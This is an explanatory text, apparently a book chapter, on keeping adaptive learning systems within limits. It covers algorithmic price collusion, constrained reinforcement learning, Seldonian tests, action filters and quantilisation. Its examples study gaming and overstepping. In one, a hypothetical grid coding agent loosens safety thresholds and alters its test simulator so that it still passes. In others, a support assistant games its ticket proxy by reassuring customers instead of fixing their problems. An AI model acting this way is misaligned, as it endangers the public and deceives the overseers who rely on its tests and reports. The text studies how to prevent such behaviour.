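In theory, combining limits on change with regular revision avoids getting stuck with a bad starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version rewards only the attributes where extra resources would currently add the most and the least value, holds the rest constant, and then chooses again. Starting from the top row of the table, the department would even out one pair of tasks at 25 hours each, then the other pair, and reach 20. In practice, limits on change are probably more useful as prompts for review than as permanent rules.

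### Pricing software and an outcome nobody ruled out

Sellers that let software set their prices usually tell it to maximise profit. They needn't mention what customers pay, because competition is supposed to keep prices down. Automated pricing is common. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a sample of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, in which more than a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015.

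Calvano and colleagues simulated a market with two sellers. Each used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how much profit each possible price should bring, now and later, in each situation. After every sale period, the program adjusts one entry in the table:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives future profit. Each program chose among 15 prices and stored only the two prices from the previous period. It usually picked the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried another at random, less often as time went on.

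The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating or being told to cooperate. At the competitive price, neither seller can increase its immediate profit by changing only its own price. The programs' profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. With three or four sellers, the effect was smaller but still substantial.

When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the high price. They interpreted this as punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable. Programs without memory, which can't punish a price cut, priced close to the competitive level. The researchers acknowledge that learning was slow, typically taking about 850,000 periods at moderate settings, and that their work is a proof of concept.

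### Whether the programs really punish each other

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the simulation with 1,024 pairs of programs. They also found high prices, on average about two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. They then switched off learning and examined what the programs would do.

A forced price increase set off much the same price war as a forced cut, even though a seller protecting high prices has no reason to punish an increase. In 914 pairs of programs, prices returned to the same pattern from every possible starting point, so their return after a cut is not evidence that the programs were punishing cuts. A one-period cut lost money in 92% of pairs, as the punishment theory predicts. But the best possible departure from the high prices would have raised profit by 17.5% on average, and prices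 stayed high because the programs never found it.

When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs, with learning still off, the excess over the competitive price fell by 80%. Each program had apparently adapted to its training partner. The drop is less reassuring for software that keeps learning, because when Calvano and colleagues re-paired their programs with learning on, profits fell sharply at first but then partly recovered.

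Other researchers doubt that the simulations resemble real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes little evidence that sellers commonly use Q-learning, and cites a study in which programs that experimented enough did not collude. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) warns against equating high prices with collusion. However, *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds that much simpler software, which estimates demand and then picks the most profitable price, can also keep prices high without threats or punishment.

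The dispute affects which boundary to choose, because forbidding software to retaliate against price cuts would not address prices that are high for another reason. A ceiling on the seller's margin (its price minus its costs) applies whatever keeps prices high.

### Evidence from petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that adopting the software raised margins only for stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it.

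In an earlier summary of the study with the same title, Clark and Ershov (2023) put the average increase at about 15%, and at almost 40% in small markets where every station adopted. Stations in those markets also became quicker to match a rival's price cut, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The estimates changed during the research. An earlier working paper by Assad gave 9% overall for markets with competition and 28% for two-station markets where both stations adopted.

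The researchers couldn't see which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as more price changes per day or faster reactions to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter when at least two kinds of change occurred within four weeks. Stations with rising margins may have been more likely to adopt, so the researchers used how widely each station's brand had adopted the software to account for this. The contrast between markets makes weaker competition a plausible explanation. But the study can't show whether the programs independently learned to keep prices high or whether competitors bought the same product, and Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of wrongdoing.

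### What the law requires

Competition law doesn't generally forbid high prices in themselves. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of language models as price-setters, notes that a violation generally requires an agreement, so it is unclear who would be liable when no human intended to collude. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), high prices are generally lawful when independent programs set them without ever communicating, and the American cases up to then had involved agreements. In *Topkins*, for example, poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and wrote code to carry out the agreement.

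It is riskier for competitors to use the same supplier's pricing software. Clark and Ershov report that by mid-2023, tenants and others had filed more than 20 lawsuits claiming that landlords used RealPage's software to coordinate rents. Rules specific to shared pricing software vary by place and may be stricter than the general law, so a company needs to check which ones apply to it.

Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could test pricing software in simulated markets before sellers use it, and flag programs that respond to price cuts in order to keep prices high. Given Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's results, such a test should also measure the prices themselves, include unfamiliar competitors and let the programs keep learning.

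A pricing boundary could cap the average weekly margin in each local market. However, the seller profits from the high margins that the cap would prevent, so it has little reason to adopt one or to set it low enough to be useful. When the people who need protection are outside the company, a regulator or someone else outside it may have to set the level and control any changes.

### The argument that fixed objectives lead to catastrophe

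Customers can usually recover from paying too much for petrol. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a sufficiently capable system tends to cause far worse harm if it has a fixed consequentialist objective, which scores only outcomes, not how the system achieved them.

One example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. It is scored by a proxy that counts power cuts and checks whether its code passes tests in a simulator. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce the number of cuts, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

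Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. A robot with random controls falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that understands the world perfectly but pursues a random goal might rearrange everything people depend on. A catastrophe is any result worse than a threshold chosen between these two outcomes, so the term can cover results only somewhat worse than those of an untrained system.

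Their main theorem sets a minimum on how much information about people's preferences a safe objective must contain:

information needed ≥ (1 / attainability) × rarity factor

Attainability is the best chance a capable system has of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The rarity factor grows as safe outcomes become rarer among those that an unrelated goal would produce. In effect, the designer has to identify safe outcomes, including many alternatives in case the system can't reach the first ones.

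If 1 outcome in 100 is safe, each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and the system must end up safe at least half the time, the simplest version of Marklund and colleagues' formula requires at least 2.3 million bits. That is about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. They get prohibitive amounts by assuming that one outcome, a complete record of future requests, data and logs, takes terabytes to specify, and that the designer may need millions or billions of alternatives.

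Those amounts depend on the assumption that outcomes are unrelated, so that knowing one record is good reveals nothing about another that differs by a single timestamp. The paper acknowledges this limitation and extends the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that are equally good. It argues that the requirement stays large, but it assumes that all the outcomes in a group are equally attainable, which is doubtful for broad groups. An agent might be unable to produce one exact year of log entries, yet easily able to produce some year in which the lights stay on. If it can almost always reach some outcome in a safe group, the multiplier 1/attainability shrinks to about 1.

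Because of this weakness, the theorem doesn't prove that safe objectives need impossibly long descriptions. But a short description can still be unsafe, as the example showed when the agent found a way around "few power cuts".

The theorem also assumes that the designer sets the objective once, before the system learns about its environment, and that the system then finds the best possible way to pursue it. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether continually revising the objective would prevent catastrophe, and when systems with frozen weights are safe. Adaptive systems often change only their policy. If the script that computes the reward stays the same, the objective is still fixed.

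They prove that restraining optimisation enough can make a system with a crude proxy better than an untrained one. They accept that designers can correct a known failure, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list. A ban on certain actions can cover many failures at once. If the grid's owner forbids the coding agent to change safety thresholds or the simulator, and software the agent can't alter enforces the ban, nobody has to foresee every blackout that such changes could cause.

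## Making the learner stay within the limits

A constraint is a boundary in a form that the learning algorithm or the surrounding software can enforce. Software can enforce a ban on changing safety thresholds by refusing the command. No single reply breaks a floor of 60 solved tickets per 100, so the learning algorithm has to enforce that constraint by balancing one kind of reply against another.

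### Two numbers instead of one

An ordinary learner raises its reward. A constrained learner also keeps count of a cost, which can be anything the people responsible want less of, such as collisions or unsolved tickets. Its task is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where π is the policy, J(π) is the total reward that policy can expect, J_C(π) is the total cost it can expect, and d is the limit. A floor fits this form once somebody turns it round: at least 60 solved tickets in 100 means at most 40 unsolved.

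*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) adds a stricter standard for learners that can do harm while they are still learning. Ideally, every policy so far obeys the limit, not just the final one. This is the standard that matters for an adaptive system, because it never reaches a final policy and each one it uses along the way serves real people.

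The support assistant solves 68 − 38s tickets per 100 when it reassures a share s of its customers. The floor of 60 therefore allows s to reach 8/38, or 21%, which gives a score of 73.2. The assistant solved 68 before it learned anything, so constrained learning loses 8 solved tickets per 100 and raises the score by 3.2 points. That trade makes sense only if a ticket that nobody reopens is worth something in itself, for instance because it saves staff time. If the company cares only about solved problems, it should turn the learning off or find a better signal.

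### Why a fixed penalty fails

The obvious way to make a learner respect a limit is to subtract a penalty for each unsolved ticket. With a penalty weight λ, the assistant's reward per 100 tickets becomes

70 + 15s − λ(32 + 38s)

Moving from no reassurance to full reassurance changes this by 15 − 38λ. If λ is below 15/38, or about 0.39, the change is positive and the assistant reassures everyone. If λ is above 15/38, the change is negative and the assistant fixes every ticket. At exactly 15/38, every mixture gives the same value, so nothing makes the learner settle on 21%.

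The behaviour flips like this because both quantities change in a straight line. If each extra reassurance did more harm than the one before, some fixed weight would produce 60 solved tickets. But to find that weight, the company would have to know how the harm grew with each reassurance, and it would need a new weight whenever its customers or products changed.

The number 0.39 is still useful because it measures how many points the score would rise if the floor were lowered by one ticket. You can use it to show anyone who asks for a lower floor how small the gain would be.

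### Letting the penalty adjust itself

The Lagrangian method, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, changes the weight as learning proceeds. One round goes as follows:

1. The system runs its current policy and records the reward and the cost.
2. The software subtracts the limit from the cost. The result is positive if the policy breaks the limit.
3. It updates the penalty weight: new λ = old λ + K × (cost − limit), or zero if that would be negative. K sets how fast the weight moves.
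4. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase reward − λ × cost, and the next round begins.

The penalty's weight, λ, rises while the policy breaks the limit, until the penalty outweighs the reward gained by breaking it. When the policy is well within the limit, λ falls and the learner can go back to increasing its reward. Because λ adjusts this way, nobody has to guess the right weight in advance.

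The problem occurs in the intermediate rounds. Suppose the assistant starts with no reassurance and no penalty. In each round, λ rises by 0.01 for every unsolved ticket above the 40 allowed, or falls by 0.01 for every ticket below. The share s then changes by 0.01 × (15 − 38λ), staying between 0 and 1. The last column of the table shows a variant of the method.

| Round | Penalty weight λ | Solved per 100 | Solved per 100 with a faster-reacting penalty |
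|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 47.4 | 50.5 |
| 6 | 0.39 | 45.3 | 51.9 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 51.3 | 56.4 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 62.2 | 60.4 |
| 12 | 0.69 | 68.0 | 62.2 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 67.7 | 61.0 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 58.0 | 59.5 |
| 24 | 0.40 | 52.2 | 59.7 |

The weight doesn't pass 0.39, the value that would hold the assistant steady, until round 7. By then the assistant reassures more than half its customers. The weight keeps rising even as the number of solved tickets recovers, because the update depends on the size of the violation and not on whether it is growing or shrinking. This pushes the assistant back to fixing everything. The weight then falls and the cycle repeats.

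In this example the swings never die out. Once they are regular, λ returns to its starting value at the end of each swing, so the shortfalls and surpluses cancel and the average is 60. A yearly report would show the company exactly at its floor, although about half of the policies it released were below it.

### Damping the swings

Real problems usually have some curvature, which shrinks the swings, but Stooke and colleagues still saw overshoot or slow oscillation in most of the simulated environments they tried. The known proofs that the method eventually finds the best permitted policy require λ to change more slowly than the policy, so the learner may go through many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

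Their remedy comes from control engineering. The ordinary update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. Stooke and colleagues add a proportional term and a derivative term. The proportional term responds to the size of the current violation, so the penalty rises at once and falls as soon as the violation shrinks. The derivative term responds when the cost is growing, even if it is still within the limit, and ignores falling costs.

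The last column of the table shows the effect of adding a proportional term of 0.02 for each unsolved ticket above or below the limit. With this term, the number solved drops to about 50 instead of 45, and it stays within one ticket of the floor after round 16.

Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The robots ranged from a simple moving point to a four-legged machine with twelve joints. In all four tasks they studied in detail, the proportional term reduced the total amount by which policies exceeded the limit, over a wide range of K. Raising K alone also removed the swings, but the robots then collected less reward because the penalty jumped between extremes and interrupted their learning. In one of the harder tasks, the derivative term prevented the overshoot and slowed the approach to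 the limit, which gives people monitoring a live system more time to step in.

The units of the reward also matter. If the company multiplied the assistant's score by ten, the steady value of λ would become 3.9, and a weight rising at the old speed would take far too long to reach it. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost according to how strongly reward and cost each pull on the policy. For the assistant, the ratio of the two pulls is 15/38, and rescaling by this ratio makes the steady value 1 whatever the units. With this correction, learning in one Safety Gym task went almost identically when the researchers multiplied or divided the rewards by ten.

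An older alternative, Constrained Policy Optimization, keeps each update small enough to predict its effect on the quantity being limited, so every policy nearly satisfies the limit. It takes more computation, and Stooke and colleagues note that simple Lagrangian methods did as well or better in an earlier Safety Gym comparison.

All these methods need a measurement of the cost soon after each policy runs. In Safety Gym, the simulator reports a collision immediately, but the support company learns only after a month whether a problem is gone. If the assistant updates daily at the pace in the example, it reaches full reassurance on day 7 and stays there for three weeks before the penalty can begin to rise. Adding a proportional or derivative term doesn't help, because it uses the same delayed measurement.

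Holding each policy fixed until its own results arrive would be safer than slowing the learner down, though it would allow only about one update a month. Even at 0.7 percentage points a day, the share of customers reassured would reach the permitted 21% on day 30, when the company gets its first results, which cover only the policy of day 0.

### What other methods guarantee

A limit that holds only on average, and only after learning has settled, is a weak guarantee. Other methods offer stronger guarantees but depend on more assumptions.

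| Method | What it promises | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | The average cost meets the limit once learning settles | Cost measurements are accurate and prompt |
| Limit on tail risk | The worst cases, taken together, cost no more than a set amount on average | The data include enough of the worst cases |
| Conservative bandit | Total reward stays close to what a known policy would have earned, at every moment | Each option keeps the same average reward |
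| Seldonian algorithm | The chance of returning a policy that breaks the limit is small | Test data resemble future use |
| Action filter | The system never carries out a forbidden action | Software can recognise the action beforehand |

### Averages that hide disasters

Suppose the company requires that bad advice cost customers no more than £1 per ticket on average. A policy that costs every customer £1 meets this limit, but so does one that costs 9,999 customers nothing and the ten-thousandth £10,000.

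A limit on tail risk distinguishes the two policies because it applies to the average loss over only the worst cases, a measure known as conditional value at risk. Over the worst 1% of tickets, the first policy still costs £1 per ticket. The second costs £100 per ticket, because one in every hundred of those customers loses £10,000. A tail limit of £20 would therefore rule out the second policy, but it would still permit a loss of £200,000 to one customer in a million.

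Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, extended the Lagrangian method to tail limits. They proved that their algorithms settle on a policy that no small change could improve, and demonstrated them on an online marketing problem. Because the algorithms still adjust the penalty weight by trial and error, the learner can also break a tail limit during training.

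Measurement is the main difficulty. A sample of 400 audited tickets contains only four from the worst 1%, and has about a 4% chance of including at least one case of a harm that affects one customer in 10,000. For rare and severe harms, an operator usually has to rely on forbidding the actions that could cause them.

### Exploring without falling far behind

A bandit is a learner that repeatedly chooses among a few options and sees the reward only for the one it picked. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) considered a company that wants to try new strategies without letting its revenue fall far below what its existing strategy would have earned. Their requirement applies throughout learning, so large early losses would violate it even if later gains made up for them.

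The algorithm tries an unfamiliar option only if its total would stay high enough even if that option performed as badly as the data allow. Otherwise it uses the existing strategy. Suppose the support company accepts a total of solved tickets up to 10% below what fixing everything would have achieved. Before the assistant has any evidence about a new kind of reply, it must assume that the reply never solves a ticket, so it can use the reply on only one ticket in ten. Once it has enough data to be confident that the reply solves at least half of the tickets it is used on, the assistant can use it on about 38% of tickets.

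Wu and colleagues proved that this caution reduces the learner's long-run reward only slightly when each option has a fixed average reward, and that no algorithm could do much better under the same requirement. Their experiments used artificial data.

Because the requirement applies to the running total, good behaviour early on leaves room for failures later. After 10,000 tickets handled the old way, the assistant could fail 1,111 customers in a row and still meet the requirement. An operator who can't accept that should apply the requirement to each week separately.

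The company must also apply the algorithm to the right quantity. If the algorithm protects the count of tickets that aren't reopened, it won't restrain reassurance, because reassurance scores higher on that count than fixing does (85 versus 70).

### No new policy without a passed test

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed what they call Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user of the algorithm states the unwanted behaviour and the highest acceptable chance of getting it, such as 5%. The algorithm then does three things:

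1. It splits the data in two and uses one part to find a promising policy.
2. It uses the other part to calculate, at the chosen level of confidence, how badly that policy might break the limit.
3. It returns the policy if even this pessimistic figure is within the limit. Otherwise it reports that it has found no solution.

In one demonstration, Thomas and colleagues predicted the later grades of Brazilian university students from their entrance exams. Standard methods made systematically different errors for men and women. The Seldonian versions kept that difference within a set limit but were slightly less accurate. In another demonstration, they adjusted insulin doses for simulated patients with diabetes while guarding against dangerously low blood sugar.

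The algorithm can often return no new policy, which is inconvenient but harmless if the old policy was tolerable. If a new version of the support assistant truly solves 62 tickets per 100, a test on about 1,600 held-out tickets has only about an even chance of showing with 95% confidence that it solves at least 60. Old records may not help, because they contain no evidence about kinds of reply that nobody was using.

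Frequent updates weaken the guarantee. Suppose a system proposes a new policy every day, each policy narrowly violates the limit, and each is tested on fresh data with a 5% chance of wrongly passing. The chance that at least one passes within 30 days is 79%. Reusing the same test data raises the risk further, because the system gradually selects policies that happen to do well on those cases. The company would have to require a higher confidence level for each test or run fewer tests.

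### Filters on single actions

A filter checks each action the policy chooses before it takes effect. Unlike the methods based on averages, it works from the first day of learning, whatever the policy has learned.

Some filters correct actions rather than block them. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), Dalal and colleagues used past data to predict how each action would change a quantity such as a robot's distance from a wall. If the predicted value crossed the limit, the filter substituted the nearest action that stayed within it. In their simulated tasks, the learner never broke the limits. But simple predictions are fairly accurate for physical quantities like distance because these change smoothly, and a customer's response to a sentence is much harder to predict.

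Stooke and colleagues use learned constraints because people often can't describe a hazard as a list of forbidden actions or situations. A filter on the support assistant can block a refund above £100 or any reply that asks for a password. But it can't block misleading reassurance without first detecting it, and the same sentence may be honest or misleading depending on whether an engineer is working on the fault.

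### A language model that tunes recommenders within a budget

A filter is most reliable when the software can calculate the cost of an action before taking it. Meta has used such a filter on two live services. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that repeatedly adjusts a recommender's settings to increase engagement while a running cost stays within a fixed budget. The model improves by reading a record of its earlier decisions and their results, without any change to its weights.

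Each cycle lasts three days. Software gives the model current statistics, its decisions from the last three cycles and an estimate of what the latest one achieved. The model then proposes new settings. If they exceed the budget, a separate optimiser replaces them with the closest settings that fit. For example, if three sources of videos share a budget of 100 and the model proposes 50, 40 and 25, the optimiser subtracts 5 from each.

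Azhar and colleagues divided the work this way because a language model can't by itself guarantee that its numbers stay within a strict budget. With this division, bad reasoning by the model doesn't lead to overspending. The method also doesn't require tuning a penalty weight, and it doesn't exceed the budget along the way.

On a video service, the model set how many candidate videos each source could supply. Its first proposal slightly increased watch time, and its second went too far and had no measurable effect. The version Meta deployed raised viewing sessions by 0.16% and watch time by 0.15% without additional serving cost. For new users the service had little data on, separate settings raised sessions by 0.23%. On another service, the model set how much computing power to use for each group of users. Its first change saved millions of dollars a year. It then extended the change to more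 groups, which increased the savings by 44% with no statistically significant change in engagement.

These figures come from Meta's own A/B tests, which involved millions of users, and the account gives no margins of error. They are decent evidence that a learner can still improve under a strict limit. They offer little evidence about protecting people, because the budget limits only what the company spends. The objective is still engagement, and no constraint covers how the extra viewing affects viewers.

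A limit on viewers' well-being would also be much harder to enforce with the same optimiser, since nobody can calculate how a setting will affect well-being before trying it. The model's memory is about nine days, so it would probably miss harm that builds up over months. Azhar and colleagues expect automatic safeguards to replace human supervision gradually as confidence grows. That may be reasonable for computing costs, but it would remove the people best placed to notice an effect that no constraint covers.

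### When the system changes its users

Most of these guarantees weaken if the system causes auto-induced distribution shift by changing the people it serves.

A Lagrangian method keeps measuring outcomes, so it can adjust when customers change, provided the measure still works. Suppose repeated reassurance lowers expectations so far that a quarter of the customers with unsolved problems tell staff that everything is fine. If the assistant then reassures 56% of customers, it solves only 47 tickets per 100, but the recorded number stays at the floor of 60. Tail limits have the same weakness, with even less warning because the cases they depend on are rare.

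Conservative bandits compare a new policy with the old one, but this comparison becomes unreliable if frustrated customers with difficult problems leave. Both policies will then look better on the easy cases that remain. The running total can stay above its minimum while the company loses the customers that minimum was meant to protect.

The result of a Seldonian test applies to the people in its data. If the company collected that data before release, it comes from customers whom the new policy hasn't yet influenced, so a policy that passes may still break the limit after three months of use. Repeating the test on recent customers helps if the test measures something that reflects how the policy has changed them.

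Filters are the method least affected by changes in users. A ban on unauthorised transfers keeps working as long as it depends only on the transfer itself, but a filter that relies on predicting how a user will react needs the same fresh evidence as the other methods.

An operator can also measure the influence itself and limit it. The support company could use its system logs to identify customers affected by a fault, then compare how often the fault is reported by customers the assistant has served for months and by a random group that has dealt only with staff. If the assistant's customers report far fewer faults, it has probably taught them not to complain. A limit on that gap would apply even when every other figure looked healthy.

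### The constraint has a proxy too

The company phones customers to learn whether a problem is gone, but their answers are themselves only a proxy. A sceptic can fairly object that constrained learning moves the difficulty from the reward to the cost.

The objection is partly right, and a bad constraint can do harm. Suppose the assistant discovers a third kind of reply, which reassures customers and persuades them to tell anyone who calls that the matter is closed. If the assistant gives this reply to everyone, 85 of every 100 tickets are not reopened, 70 count as solved, and 20 are really solved. Without the floor, the reply would score no better than plain reassurance, which also gets 85. With the floor, it is the only reply that scores 85 and passes, so the assistant learns to give it. It then really solves 20 problems per 100, compared with 30 if there were no constraint.

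Still, the learner has less reason to exploit flaws in a measure when it is used as a constraint than when it is used as a reward. It always gains from raising a reward, but gains nothing by lowering a measure that is already within its limit. A reward also has to score a great many cases, so scoring each one must be inexpensive, whereas the company can check a limit with a few hundred careful interviews. And if the company sets separate limits on phone reports, cancellations and faults visible in its logs, the assistant has to satisfy all of them. If the company instead added those measures into one reward, a large gain on one could offset a loss on another.

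The method also affects how much information the learner gets about the measure. A Lagrangian learner is trained on how much each case counts against the limit, so it can identify which replies to avoid. Once the company feeds it the phone results, they become training data and can no longer serve as an audit sample, so the company needs a second set of interviews that never reaches the learner. A Seldonian test returns only whether each candidate passed, which gives the learner much less to exploit.

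### Limits set by the environment

Some limits need no measure of success because the environment gives the system no way to cross them. In October 2026, OpenAI decided to train its most capable models, known as frontier models, without access to the live internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the change, and according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the models practise on stored copies of web pages instead. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) attributes the decision to the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. The limit doesn't depend on the reward, so a model has no penalty to weigh against a gain. It works only while the isolation holds, and OpenAI combines it with monitoring.

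An operator can't cut off an adaptive system so completely, since it learns from the people it serves, but can still remove access that the work doesn't require. The support assistant has to read tickets and write replies, but it doesn't need to see which customers the staff will phone, edit the interview records or change the script that computes its score.

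## Limiting how hard the system optimises

Constraints, filters and withheld permissions work only if somebody has foreseen the harm, at least roughly. The methods in this section need less foresight because they limit the optimisation itself. A system that optimises its proxy only partway, or stays close to familiar behaviour, is less likely to cause harm that nobody foresaw.

### A score with a ceiling

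A bounded objective stops rewarding improvement past a set level. This resembles satisficing, which means settling for a good enough option instead of searching for the best one. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) traces satisficing to Herbert Simon's 1956 work.

Suppose the support company decides that 72 unreopened tickets per 100 is good enough and gives no reward for anything above that. Reassuring every customer scores 85, which the software counts as 72, so this policy earns the maximum reward even though it solves only 30 problems per 100. Any policy that reassures at least 13% of customers earns the same reward, so the objective does not favour any of them over the others.

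The company can add a second instruction to choose, from all the policies that reach 72, the one that departs least from fixing every ticket. That policy reassures 13% of customers (2/15) and solves about 63 problems per 100. The protection comes from this second instruction, which needs a reference policy, in this case fixing every ticket. If the reference were reassuring everyone, the assistant would not depart from it at all and would go on solving 30 problems per 100.

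Even without the second instruction, a learner that starts from fixing and changes gradually might stop near 13%, because it gains nothing by going further. But if an odd batch of data pushed it past that point, nothing would pull it back.

The cap also has to apply to an average. Each ticket scores 0 or 1, so capping single tickets at 0.72 shrinks every success by the same amount, and reassurance still scores higher than fixing. Even with a capped average, the system has some incentive to reassure rather than fix, because averages are noisy. With batches of 100 tickets, a policy whose true average is 72 will sometimes record 76 and sometimes 68. The cap lowers the 76 to 72 but doesn't raise the 68, so the policy receives only about 70.2 on average. Reassuring everyone receives the full 72, since nearly every batch then exceeds the cap. Larger batches reduce this incentive but don't remove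 it.

### Sampling from the better part of known behaviour

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method that has the reference policy built in. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced it under the name quantilisation. A quantiliser chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction, q, of the things a reference policy might do. With q = 0.1, it could work like this:

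1. Draw 1,000 possible actions from the reference policy, for example by imitating how experienced staff reply.
2. Rank them by the proxy.
3. Pick one at random from the top 100.

Suppose that 0.1% of the reference policy's actions are harmful, or about one in this batch of 1,000. In the worst case, the harmful action scores in the top 100, and the quantiliser has a 1% chance of picking it. The risk can't rise further, because discarding 90% of the actions makes each remaining one at most ten times as likely. In general, a quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the reference policy. This holds even for harms nobody has thought of. An ordinary maximiser would pick the harmful action every time if it had the highest score.

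If the company's staff handle 2% of tickets by reassuring the customer without fixing anything, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 can raise that share to at most 20%. At 20%, it would score 73 and solve about 60 of every 100 problems.

MIRI also argues that quantilisation avoids a problem with satisficing. A satisficer might build or call on a maximiser, because that can be a very effective way to reach a "good enough" level. A quantiliser is unlikely to do this, provided the reference policy would almost never delegate its decisions in this way.

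### How to choose q

A smaller q gives a higher proxy score and a weaker guarantee. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the trade-off as a formula. If the proxy can overstate an action's value but never understate it, then

true value ≥ average proxy score of the top fraction q − k/q

where k is the average amount by which the proxy overstates the reference policy's actions. The table uses invented figures. The reference policy's actions have proxy scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and k is 1.

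| q | Average proxy score | Largest average overstatement | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 2 | 73 |
| 0.14 | 93 | 7 | 86 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 10 | 85 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 100 | −0.5 |

Moderate selection has the best guarantee here, while strong selection's is too weak to be useful. If k were 4, the best q would be about 0.28, with a guarantee of 72. The best q depends on k, so the operator has to estimate k by auditing the reference policy's behaviour before using it. If the harm is so rare that the audit finds no cases, the estimate is largely a guess.

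### Where the guarantee runs out

A quantiliser can't be much safer than its reference policy. If staff reassure 10% of customers instead of 2%, and reassurances are the highest-scoring responses, they make up the whole top tenth, so the quantiliser reassures every customer.

The formula also fails when the proxy badly understates the value of some actions. Suppose half the staff's replies contain a thorough explanation, worth 10 points that the proxy doesn't count, and the other half are curt and do 10 points of uncounted damage, so the two cancel out on average. If curt replies score slightly better on the proxy, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 sends only those. Its expected damage is double the staff's, which the 1/q limit allows, but it loses all the uncounted benefit. Carey proves that when the proxy can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

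Repeated choices weaken the limit in another way. Suppose a harm needs three unusual replies in a row, and the reference policy gives each with a 1% chance, so the sequence has a chance of one in a million. A system that quantilises each reply separately with q = 0.1 can raise each chance to 10%, and the sequence to one in a thousand. The risk has grown a thousandfold. Quantilising whole conversations would restore the tenfold limit, but the software would then have to predict how customers respond at every turn. (If the harm simply adds up from reply to reply, separate choices keep the tenfold limit.)

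An adaptive system can multiply the risk in the same way with each update. If each update uses the system's current behaviour as the new reference policy, reassurance can rise from 0.1% of tickets to 1%, then 10%, then all of them, in three updates that each stay within the limit. As with limits on change, the reference policy has to stay fixed until people have checked a replacement.

### Quantilisers in three simulated games

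Carey tested quantilisation on three games, each with a proxy that an ordinary learner exploits.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy | What the optimiser did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Drive to the finish quickly | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | Move forward without falling | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell |
| Video Pinball | Score well without trapping the ball | Score in the game | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

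The reference policies came from recordings of people playing Mountain Car (901 recordings), Hopper (3,835) and Video Pinball (380). Carey ranked the recordings by proxy score and trained each quantiliser to imitate the best of them, with q ranging from 0.5 down to 0.01.

The quantilisers did better on the intended goal than the optimisers in all three games, but they did not consistently beat plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantiliser with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitating all the players, but those with larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation.

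Of the three games, the theory gave a guarantee only for Video Pinball. A shortage of data may explain part of the gap between theory and result, since 1% of 380 recordings is about four. The guarantee also applies only to an exact quantiliser, and a network that imitates a few recordings is an approximation. An operator should therefore compare a quantiliser with the unmodified reference policy as well as with the optimiser it replaces.

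### Making departures expensive

Instead of sampling from a reference policy, a learner can pay for moving away from it:

objective = proxy reward − λ × distance from the reference policy

Developers of language models commonly limit optimisation by keeping the trained policy close to a reference policy. They usually measure the distance by comparing action probabilities, meaning how likely each policy is to take each action in a given situation. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) argues for comparing occupancy instead, which is how often each policy reaches a given situation and takes a given action there.

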